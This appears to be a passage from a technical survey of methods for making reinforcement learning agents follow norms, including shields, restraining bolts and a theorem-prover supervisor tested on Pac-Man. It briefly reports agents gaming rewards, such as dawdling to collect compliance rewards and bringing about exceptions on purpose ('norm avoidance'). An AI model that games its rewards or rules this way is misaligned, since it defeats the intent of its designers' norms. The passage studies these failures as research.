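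With a shield, a simulated car controlled by a deep neural network learned to drive round a block without crashing, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The submarine broke neither rule and performed as well as it did without a shield. In the water tank experiment, shielded agents found an optimal policy much sooner than unshielded agents did.

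The shields had very good information in these tests. The grid abstractions were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. The shield's guarantee would not hold if its oxygen reading were faulty.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A valve can prevent an overflow with certainty, but no driver can rule out every collision. A shield that blocks any action with the slightest chance of a violation may leave a car with nowhere to go. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate how risky each action is. They use model checking, a family of methods for computing exactly how likely a model is to satisfy a temporal formula. The risk v(s, a) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking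 a in s:

v(s, a) = Σ Pr(s, a, s′) min v(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the next states s′ and the minimum over the actions a′ available there, and a state that is itself a violation counts as 1. The shield allows action a if

δ · v(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At least one action always passes, since the safest action meets the condition.

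When some action carries no risk, the ratio rules out every action that carries any, for all δ above 0 and however lenient the designer meant to be. Suppose the merchant's shield covers only the deadline, so the risks are 0 for the short road, 0.1 for the ore road, 0.5 for the long road and 1 for staying home. Because the lowest risk is 0, the shield allows only the short road. A fixed ceiling of 0.25 would also allow the ore road.

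Jansen and colleagues keep the calculation small by leaving rewards out of the safety model, so it doesn't have to record what the agent has already collected. In their experiments, this made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They learned the likely behaviour of other moving agents from observation and tested the shields on PAC-MAN and on robots in a warehouse. In both cases, shielded agents committed fewer violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

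Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run, since small risks can add up. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the whole run's risk without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Their proof can be adapted to the merchant. Suppose it may enter a dangerous area on at most half its trips. The morning is rainy or sunny with equal probability, and in either weather the merchant can take a safe road or a dangerous one. It stays within the limit if it takes the dangerous road in only one kind of weather, but not if it does so in both. On a rainy morning, a shield cannot observe what the merchant would have done in sunshine, so it must either interfere with a policy that is within the limit or let through one that is not.

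The best a safe shield can do is choose arbitrarily what to allow, for instance by permitting the dangerous road in the rain but not in sunshine. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because allowing any further policy would break the safety guarantee. They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can build safe shields that approach one from records of past runs. In their experiments, these shields allowed significantly more than other safe shields, though they could require large sets of records.

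### Computing the shield while the agent runs

A shield built in advance has to cover every combination of state and action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses test environments with up to about 100,000 states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead compute the shield while the agent is running. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so a program can use that time to build a small MDP of what might happen over the next few steps and calculate the risk of each turning.

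The same group tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the slowest of 200 measurements, and looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds. Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to build a shield with a ten-step horizon for a similar setting. The online method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the answer is late. A horizon that is too short can let the agent reach a position where every option is dangerous.

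A simple learner never lost a game to a collision while training with this shield. With the shield on, it later won 96 of 100 games, while a learner trained without the shield won 54. Könighofer and colleagues then trained deep networks and tested each with and without a shield. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
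|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

When a shield was active, how the agents had been trained made little difference. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded did best, because it had experienced collisions and learned to avoid them. Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from a penalty for an action that might lead to a crash than from the crash itself. Shields are attractive because they work independently of training, but a shielded agent may therefore never learn the norm and comply only while the shield is running.

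### Rules that change on the way

Norms change more often than physical laws do. If the bandits move to another valley, the merchant's shield will cover the wrong one. Corsi and colleagues deal with this by computing a separate shield in advance for each prohibition on a fixed list. When a set of prohibitions comes into force, a program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. It then repeatedly removes any action that could lead to a state with no allowed actions, until no such dead ends remain.

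They tested the method on a simulated robot that could see obstacles only within a small square around it. Even the coarsest version divided the square into 400 cells, any of which could be blocked. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement would have meant solving 2^400 problems, whereas their method needed one shield per cell. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely they divided the robot's positions and movements. In 70 random navigation problems at each level of detail, updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the simulated robot moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so a real robot moving at that rate could not always wait for the update.

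A new shield may also leave the robot with no safe action from its current position. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle and keeping the old shield in use until the new one can take over. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided the obstacles don't move. In tests, the robot never hit anything but sometimes got stuck, which doesn't violate any prohibition.

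### Doing without a known model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that it requires a model. They also think this requirement is unavoidable, because something must indicate which actions are unsafe before the agent tries them. Several newer methods require less information but offer correspondingly weaker guarantees.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. They estimate the probabilities while the agent explores, so the shield may be strict at first and adapts as the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of possible values for the probabilities and protects against the worst of them. When these values are estimated from samples, the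 guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The paper also claims that its shield allows every policy that is safe in this worst-case sense. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield that observes only one run at a time can do this, so the two results presumably use different definitions of a shield.

Other methods replace the model with a learned estimate of risk. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of this estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use judgments about the safety of single steps to learn how likely a whole manoeuvre is to end safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with equal performance on the task.

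*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build a shield with no prior knowledge of the environment. A program builds an automaton from the agent's experience, treating situations as alike if long stretches of that experience support it, and derives the shield from the automaton. The shield has to allow actions the agent has never tried, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It can therefore prevent an accident from recurring, and sometimes prevent a similar one, but it cannot prevent the first. Violations during training fell significantly but did not disappear.

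### What a shield leaves the merchant

A shield against danger blocks the short road and the ore road before the merchant leaves home, so the merchant cannot violate the prohibition. The merchant takes the long road from the two remaining options, earns 4 and is late half the time.

If the merchant must also be certain to arrive by sunset, no action is left. Only the short road guarantees arrival by then, and the shield against danger blocks it. The merchant starts outside the winning region, so no shield can enforce both norms, and the construction doesn't determine which one to break.

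A probabilistic shield does produce a result, but a crude one. The risk of breaking at least one norm is 0.5 on the long road and 1 for every other option. The shield allows only the long road when δ is above 0.5 and allows every option otherwise, in which case the merchant goes back to the ore road. The calculation covers only whether a violation happens, so no value of δ favours the short road over the ore road, even though the ore road has twice as many dangerous entries and also a chance of being late.

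The construction also works only for safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Prohibitions qualify, and so do duties with deadlines. If the merchant must visit the market by sunset, it is clear at sunset whether it has done so. "Visit the market some day" does not qualify, because the merchant can put off the visit every morning without ever taking an action that a shield could block.

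Once a violation has happened, a safety automaton never returns to its safe states, so the agent's later actions make no difference to it. A designer can avoid this by writing the fallback into the rule from the start. "Enter at most one dangerous area, and always arrive on time" is also a safety property, and a shield for it allows only the short road, which earns 6. But the designer then has to decide in advance that arriving on time is worth one trip through a dangerous area.

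## The view that a norm is a temporal formula with a penalty for breaking it

No shield can enforce both of the merchant's norms, because every route carries some risk of breaking one. A planner can still look for the route most likely to keep both. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) showed how a robot can find the policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Later researchers kept the formulas but replaced the single probability with a separate penalty for each norm.

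### Planning for the highest probability of compliance

Robots often have tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building, so Ding and colleagues use infinite traces and Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Fin, Inf) of sets of states. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits states in Fin only finitely often and states in Inf infinitely often.

A program builds the product of the MDP and the automaton and searches it for accepting end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in each, in which the robot can remain forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. Once inside, the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by using all of the component's actions in rotation, because it then visits every state of the component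 infinitely often.

What remains is to get there. Let x(p) be the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component from state p of the product. It is 1 inside such a component and 0 in any state from which the robot cannot reach one. A linear program gives the other values:

minimise Σ x(p)

subject to x(p) ≥ Σ Pr(p, a, p′) x(p′) for every remaining state p and every action a available there

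The constraints keep x(p) at or above the value of the best action, and minimising lowers it to exactly that value. The robot then chooses an action for which the two sides of its constraint are equal.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that collects surveillance orders in one room and carries them out in two others. It may not collect a new order until it has finished the last. In one of the two surveillance rooms, each visit has a 0.8 chance of letting the robot see what it was sent to observe. The map gave an MDP with 15 states and the formula gave an automaton with 52, so their product had 780 states. The program took about 7 seconds to find a policy that fulfils the formula with probability 1. In the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic facts in the formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller. The method requires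 the transition probabilities.

The merchant's two norms make a single formula:

□¬at danger ∧ ¬((¬at market) U sundown)

The long road makes it true with probability 0.5 and the other three options make it true with probability 0, so the planner picks the long road. Revenue doesn't affect this choice, and neither does the size of the probability, as long as it is above zero. If the long road got the merchant to market on time only once in a hundred trips, the planner would still prefer it to the short road, which is always on time but breaks the other norm once.

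If bandits occupied the long road too, every option would score 0, so the planner would have no reason to prefer crossing one dangerous area to crossing two, or arriving on time to staying home all day. Kasenberg and Scheutz make the general objection that when an agent cannot keep all its norms, the maximum probability of keeping them all is zero, so every policy achieves it.

### Restraining bolts

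*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a restraining bolt as a set of pairs (φ, r), each consisting of an LTLf formula and a reward. The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in the *Star Wars* films. The agent keeps its own rewards and also receives r on every step at which the trace so far satisfies φ. Because each formula has its own reward, an agent that fails one can still gain from satisfying the others.

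The bolt and the agent may have different information. In one example, a robot waiter perceives its own position, the food and drink, and where people are. Without the bolt, it learns to take any item to anyone by the shortest path. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires the guests' identities and ages and a record of what each has received, which only the bolt has. The bolt gives the robot only the extra reward and the current state of each formula's automaton.

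De Giacomo and colleagues argue that this is enough for the robot to learn an optimal policy. Their proof appears to assume that the hidden facts affect the future only through the automaton's state. That assumption can fail. An automaton for "no alcohol to minors" changes state when a minor is served, so a robot with new guests every evening could not tell beforehand whom to refuse. The experiment had two guests in fixed places, so the robot could learn by trial and error to serve both correctly, which took about a minute of simulation.

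They also applied one bolt to two players of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The bolt required them to clear the columns from left to right. A paddle that could also shoot learned this in a five-minute run, and an ordinary paddle learned it in an hour-long run on a slightly smaller wall. De Giacomo and colleagues chose running times long enough for a compliant policy to emerge, so the results show that the method can work but don't measure its speed or reliability. They don't promise that an agent will comply during training, and they can't guarantee that it will comply afterward, because a designer may write a formula that the agent has no means of satisfying.

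### Why rewards for compliance misfire

These experiments set tasks that the agent could complete, but many norms are conditional rules that may never come into force. The natural compliance formula for O(p | q) is □(q → p), "whenever q, then p", which is true of any trace in which q never happens. In *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, a Robohub article, Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. If the car earns a reward whenever the rule is satisfied, it earns one on every empty street and may learn to prolong its trip to collect more. Neufeld and colleagues saw this in their 2024 experiments, where agents got stuck going in circles.

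They also constructed a case in which no reward works. A merchant is in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree between it and the market. Taking ore from the rock or wood from the tree earns 50, and each item earns another 100 at the market. Cutting wood is forbidden, and the merchant receives r for every step on which it obeys this rule. It can also stay where it is and make hopeless attempts to escape from bandits. After 15 attempts, it has taken too much damage and loses 50 points. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

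| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Take only the ore and go to market | 75.4 + 6.51r |
| Take ore and wood and go to market | 143.0 + 5.86r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94r |

Obeying the rule is better than cutting wood only if r is above 103.1, and going to market is better than staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0. No value of r meets both conditions, so the merchant will either cut the wood or fail to do its job. A different discount factor γ might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

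The calculation takes away r for only one step when the merchant cuts wood. Under the original definition, □(q → p) stays false after a violation, so the merchant would lose r for the rest of the trip, and any r above about 22 would deter it. Almost none of the range between 22 and 60 that would then seem usable remains if the merchant can waste time in other ways. If it can make a few failed escapes and then fight its way out and go to market, it gains from each delay once r is above about 21.6.

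De Giacomo and colleagues allow a formula to mention the end of the episode, so that the agent receives the reward only once, at the end. This removes the incentive to dawdle, but it still suits norms badly, because a merchant that breaks the rule once loses the whole reward and faces no further penalty for a second or third violation.

### Penalising the violation

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the restraining bolt, so that it penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance. A normative restraining bolt is a set of pairs (ψ, −w), where ψ is a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent violates the norm, and w is a positive number. The idea comes from Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of violation and sanction. Here the sanction is a deduction of w from the agent's reward.

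The designer can get ψ by negating the compliance formula. For O(p | q), this gives

¬□(q → p), which is equivalent to ◇(q ∧ ¬p)

so the norm is violated when q holds and p does not. The prohibition on dangerous areas becomes ◇at danger, and the prohibition on cutting wood becomes ◇(at tree ∧ extract). The second formula mentions an action, "extract", which the original bolt could not do directly because its automata read only facts about states. Norms with deadlines have violation specifications too, though longer ones.

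The agent learns in the product of its MDP with one automaton for each norm, which Neufeld and colleagues call the extended MDP. Its reward is

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ w_i V_i

where V_i is 1 if the step takes the automaton for norm i into its accepting state, meaning that the agent has just violated the norm, and 0 otherwise. A step on which no norm is in force adds nothing, so waiting no longer pays.

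A penalty can still keep an agent from its work. In the full merchant game, every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. When Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant in 2025 with only the prohibition on danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. It did this because it had no permissible way to go anywhere, not because it was rewarded for complying. The norm by itself requires only that the merchant avoid danger.

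### Repeated violations and exceptions

The automaton for the prohibition on danger returns to its starting state after each violation, so that the agent isn't penalized after it stops breaking the prohibition. For a duty to keep something true until a deadline, Neufeld and colleagues return the automaton to its state just before the violation, because the duty is still in force and the agent can break it again on the next step.

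A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any of the norms from any state. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues wrote these resets into the transition function and proved that such a policy minimises the expected number of violations of every norm, with later violations discounted. The result follows almost directly from the definitions because, with the resets, each violation contributes exactly one unit of penalty. Without them it would be false. Discounting also lets the agent gain by putting violations off. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts for about a third of one committed now. A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once. The merchant at home has no such action, because only the short road is best for the deadline and it is not best for avoiding danger.

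The designer encodes a permission as an exception whose reward cancels the penalty. Suppose entering a dangerous area carries a penalty of 5, but merchants with an armed escort may enter. The designer adds the pair (◇(at danger ∧ escort), +5). An escorted merchant then triggers both formulas on the same step, and the reward and penalty sum to zero. The reward must equal the penalty. If it were larger, the merchant would gain by entering dangerous areas with an escort.

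Even with matching numbers, an agent can bring about the exception on purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. A merchant that may cut wood only while it carries none could drop its wood beside every tree, though in the merchant game it has no reason to, because it loses points for dropping goods away from the market. Whether this is abuse depends on the purpose of the exception, which the formula doesn't contain.

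### The 2024 case studies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on the full merchant game. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas, and it can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which fails. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and to fight. The researchers then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

The "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must hand over its goods. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had shown in earlier work that joining such a pair in one formula loses the second norm. A merchant that never enters a dangerous area satisfies both norms automatically, so the joint formula is equivalent to the prohibition alone, and once the merchant has entered, the formula is false whatever it does next.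 With separate penalties, 5 for entering and 120 for not handing over the goods, the merchant still has a reason to hand them over after entering. It was forced through the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, and it then avoided the second, although going through would have brought in more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the resets it would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

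The "environmentally friendly" merchant was not allowed to cut wood unless it had none. It had a penalty of 100 for cutting and a reward of 100 for the exception, and it cut wood once. The third merchant had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50 points, and it took a shorter, less profitable route.

These are the right behaviours, and a single formula cannot produce the pacifist one. But the evidence is one learned route for each set of norms on a small map, and the designers found the penalties by trial and error. They later developed a method for computing weights, which gives 2.9 and 67.7 as the smallest sufficient values for the two pacifist norms, so the hand-picked values were well above the minimum.

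### How the weights choose the merchant's route

In the four-route example, an option's value is its revenue, minus the penalty for each dangerous entry, minus the lateness penalty times the probability of being late.

| Penalty per entry | Penalty for lateness | Long road | Short road | Ore road | Staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.7 | −3 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | −8 |
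| 7 | 8 | 0 | −1 | −4.8 | −8 |

With penalties of 3 and 3, the merchant takes the ore road and breaks the prohibition twice, because the extra revenue exceeds the penalties. With 5 and 8, it takes the short road, which is certain to break a norm. The planner that maximises the probability of compliance could never choose this road, but a merchant penalised for each violation can prefer one certain entry to an even chance of being late. With 7 and 8, it takes the long road again.

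If the penalty for lateness is 8, the short road is best for any penalty per entry between 3.2 and 6, so the designer doesn't need an exact figure. If both penalties are very large, the merchant's choice depends on their ratio and no longer on revenue. The merchant then takes the short road if the penalty for lateness is more than twice the penalty per entry, and the long road if it is less than twice. Very large penalties therefore keep the merchant off the ore road, but the designer still has to decide which norm matters more.

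### The case for formulas with penalties

Those who favour this approach want the precision of logic without its rigidity. Each norm is a separate formula that a person can read, and its penalty represents only how much the norm matters. A program derives from the formula which combinations of states and actions violate the norm, whereas a programmer who writes penalties by hand has to work these out and may get them wrong. The program can also store each automaton as a table, so the agent only looks up the next state and does no logical reasoning while it runs.

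A bolt needs only the labels, not a model of the environment, and the agent learns the rest from experience. Ding's planner, by contrast, requires the transition probabilities, and a shield requires at least a rough description of what can happen. Because the bolt only changes the reward and adds the automata's states to what the agent observes, it can be combined with many learning algorithms, including those for deep networks. However, the agent has to commit violations during training to learn their penalties.

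Violation is a normal event in this framework. An agent with a normative bolt incurs a penalty when it breaks a norm, but it still has reason to keep its other norms, to make amends where a norm requires it, and to avoid further violations. By contrast, a shield that has failed has nothing more to enforce, and further violations make no difference to a formula that is already false.

The 2024 version had faults that its designers acknowledge: penalties had to be set by trial and error, an optimal policy was not guaranteed to minimize violations, and the agent had to be retrained whenever the norms changed. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues addressed the last problem by having the agent keep a separate table of Q-values for each norm, so that it can switch off a norm by setting its weight to zero. In their test, a merchant forbidden to cut wood received permission to cut some after 15 steps.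 It passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and left the rest alone. Switching off a norm may not give the best policy for the remaining norms, because the agent learned their Q-values while planning to obey the whole set.

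## The view that norms need a reasoner that handles exceptions

A common traffic rule forbids drivers from proceeding at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses this rule to show what a machine must work out to tell a violation from a permitted turn. It has to treat turning right as a way of proceeding, so that the permission counts as an exception to the prohibition. It also needs a test for "safe", such as counting movement within a metre of another object as unsafe.

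A normative restraining bolt would express the permission as a reward that exactly cancels a penalty. Researchers who favour a reasoner prefer to keep the norms in a form close to a legal text and have a program derive which apply in each situation.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Most of this work uses defeasible deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules, and a superiority relation that settles which of two conflicting rules prevails. There are three kinds of rule:

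| Kind | Symbol | Effect when its conditions hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | → | the conclusion follows without exception | sparrow → bird |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | the conclusion follows unless something defeats it | bird ⇒ flies |
| Defeater | ⇝ | blocks the opposite conclusion but establishes nothing | penguin ⇝ ¬flies |

Each rule also has a subscript. A constitutive rule has a C, and its conclusion is a fact. A regulative rule has an O, and its conclusion is an obligation, or a prohibition if the conclusion is negated. A defeater with an O is a permission.

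To derive that p is obligatory, a theorem prover has to do two things:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for p whose conditions all hold.
2. Check every rule for ¬p, and show either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger rule for p, whose conditions hold, defeats it.

Take the prohibition on dangerous areas and the exception for merchants with an escort:

ban: ⇒_O ¬at danger

pass: escort ⇝_O at danger

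guard: armed guard →_C escort

When the merchant is alone one morning, "ban" applies because it has no conditions. The only rule against it is "pass", whose condition fails because nothing establishes "escort". The prover therefore derives the prohibition on entering. The next morning the merchant hires an armed guard. The rule "guard" now yields "escort", so "pass" applies, and no stronger rule defeats it. The prover can no longer derive the prohibition, so the merchant may enter. The merchant has no duty to enter, because "pass" is a defeater and cannot establish anything.

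Suppose the town later closes the dangerous areas after landslides, even to merchants with guards. A legislator only has to add the rule "landslide ⇒_O ¬at danger" and rank it above "pass", without changing the three older rules or assigning any numbers. After a landslide, the prover again derives the prohibition.

If "ban" were a strict rule, the permission would have no effect. If "pass" were a defeasible rule, it would oblige the merchant to enter whenever it had an escort. That obligation would contradict "ban", and without a ranking between the two rules, the prover would derive neither obligation.

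### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues connected SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and eats 97 food pellets, worth 10 points each, while two ghosts wander at random. Each step subtracts a point, winning adds 500, and colliding with a ghost loses the game. After Pac-Man eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. In "vegan" Pac-Man, a variant that Noothigattu and colleagues introduced in 2019, eating ghosts is forbidden, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

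The normative supervisor sits between the agent's perception and its policy. At each step it works as follows:

1. The agent sends its current state and the actions available to it.
2. One translator turns the state into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)", "a ghost is at (2, 5)" and "the ghost is scared". Another turns the norms into rules.
3. SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
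4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value among the rest.

The norm is about eating ghosts, but the agent can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. Constitutive norms connect eating to these actions. With Pac-Man at (2, 3), a ghost at (2, 5) counts as within range to the north, because it could step into the cell that Pac-Man is about to enter. If a scared ghost is within range to the north and eating ghosts is forbidden, then going north is forbidden. This reading is cautious, since the ghost may well move the other way.

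When every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and counts how many rules then apply and how many are defeated. It chooses the action with the most applied rules relative to defeated ones, measured by subtracting the second count from the first, and the agent's policy breaks ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle of the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, which favors the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The supervisor also reports the situation so that people can later examine why the agent broke a norm.

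### What vegan Pac-Man did

The first tests of the vegan norm ran for 100 games each. An agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate none, and one that had learned to avoid all ghosts ate about three. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) then tested a larger set of norm bases, running 1,000 games for each. The table gives the results for the agent that had learned to hunt.

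| Norms in force | Games won (%) | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7 | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3 | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Vegan, but anything goes after one violation | 91.4 | 1,232 | 48 | 49 |
| Vegan, but after a violation that colour is allowed | 90.6 | 1,216 | 25 | 43 |
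| Vegan, and eat no power pellets | 13.9 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0 | −175 | 0 | 0 |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man scored fewer points but won almost as many games. It still ate 43 ghosts, and Neufeld and colleagues prove that it had no choice in these cases. The supervisor runs out of compliant actions only when Pac-Man is in a passage between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent, which relied on training alone, ate about 30 ghosts per 1,000 games, a rate measured over 100 games. The supervisor therefore has no clear advantage in the number of violations, but unlike training alone, it can give a reason for each decision.

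The reports proved useful in an early test of the vegetarian norm, in which Pac-Man ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering the places where this could happen while a ghost was near, and the next test had no such accident. They could not show that the new norm was responsible, because a better-trained Pac-Man later ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games with or without it.

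Two of the norm bases contain a permission that takes effect after a violation. When one violation made it permissible to eat any ghost, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. When the violation permitted eating only ghosts of the same colour, it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards led the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. Such a permission gives an agent something to gain from its first violation, but the rise from about 43 violations is small and could be due to chance.

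They also added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tested this on one recorded situation in which Pac-Man could not comply with the vegan norm. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because any other move would have broken two norms instead of one.

The two norm bases that involve power pellets show the weakness of checking one step at a time. Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but it won only 13.9% of games when eating them was forbidden. Its policy still valued the pellets, so when the supervisor blocked the way to one, the next best action was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then waited beside the pellet until a ghost caught it. The prohibition also created four more dead ends where ghosts could trap Pac-Man.

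### Using the supervisor as a teacher

A self-driving car with such a supervisor might plan a route along a private road and learn only at the entrance that it may not use it. It then has to turn round. If the road leading there is one-way, it cannot turn round legally either. Neufeld's remedy in 2022 was to use the prover during training, so that the agent learns to plan around the norms. After each action a in state s, the agent receives a second reward:

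R_N(s, a) = −1 if the theory for s proves that a is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

The agent keeps one table of Q-values for this reward and another for its ordinary task. In each state it considers only the actions with the highest normative value and picks the one that is best for the task. This is a lexicographic ordering, in which the lower objective only breaks ties. Doubling the penalty doubles every normative value without changing their order, so the penalty's size makes no difference and the designer has no weights to tune.

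Neufeld tested this on a maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The norm was now an abstract duty to be benevolent. Under the constitutive norms, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. The table shows the results of 1,000 games after 9,000 games of training.

| Training | Supervisor active during play | Games won (%) | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
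|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5 | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6 | 25 | 0 |
| Task and norms | no | 82.0 | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task and norms | yes | 86.3 | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play much worse. Normative training alone removed five sixths of the violations. The agent with both won most often and ate only one ghost, in the power pellet accident described above. Adding the two Q-values with a suitable weight, instead of ranking them, gave identical results. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained the agent again, it went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game.

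The larger maze had too many states for a table, so the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the situation. Under the strict ranking, Pac-Man stayed where it started, the only place where it was guaranteed to break no norm. The weighted version played normally and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, or 21 with the supervisor switched on. But it did not act on a permission to eat blue ghosts, because its features did not distinguish ghosts by colour. Neufeld had to add a feature before training could reflect the permission. The supervisor did not need the new feature because it read the colours directly.

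### Counting violations

A penalty of −1 for any forbidden action treats all violations alike. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, illustrates the problem using the "pacifist" merchant from the restraining-bolt tests. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, where it is already violating the prohibition, so it receives −1 whether it fights or obeys the fallback duty to give up its goods. It fights because fighting brings a higher reward.

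The new version counts violations instead. It adds the chosen action to the theory as a fact and records a violation for each obligation that the prover can derive but cannot show to be met. Fighting in the dangerous area now counts as two violations and unloading the goods as one. The agent first selects the actions with the highest normative Q-value, then among those the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and finally the best one for its task. The merchant hands over its goods and avoids the second dangerous area.

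This definition also fixed a problem with how the older supervisor handled "counts as". Suppose that the merchant must negotiate when bandits attack, and that unloading its goods and singing both count as negotiating. The older supervisor could only exclude actions it had proved forbidden, so it would have had to turn the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing. These duties would conflict because the agent can do only one thing at a time. The new supervisor takes the action as given and checks whether "negotiate" follows from it, which it does for both unloading and singing.

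On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant learned to enter the second one, committing one violation, because going round it would have led through two more. However, the long-run value counts the steps on which the agent violates any norm, regardless of how many it breaks on each, so the agent would prefer one step that breaks three norms to two steps that break one each. The number of violations matters only when actions have exactly the same long-run value. Such ties are likely when the values are stored in a small table but rare when a neural network estimates them.

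Neufeld also avoided running the prover during training by computing a table in advance. This "normative filter" lists how many violations each action would cause under every combination of relevant labels. Building it took 484 milliseconds for the merchant, and training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542. The table doubles in size with each additional label the norms mention, so the method suits short rulebooks better than long ones.

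### Answer-set programming

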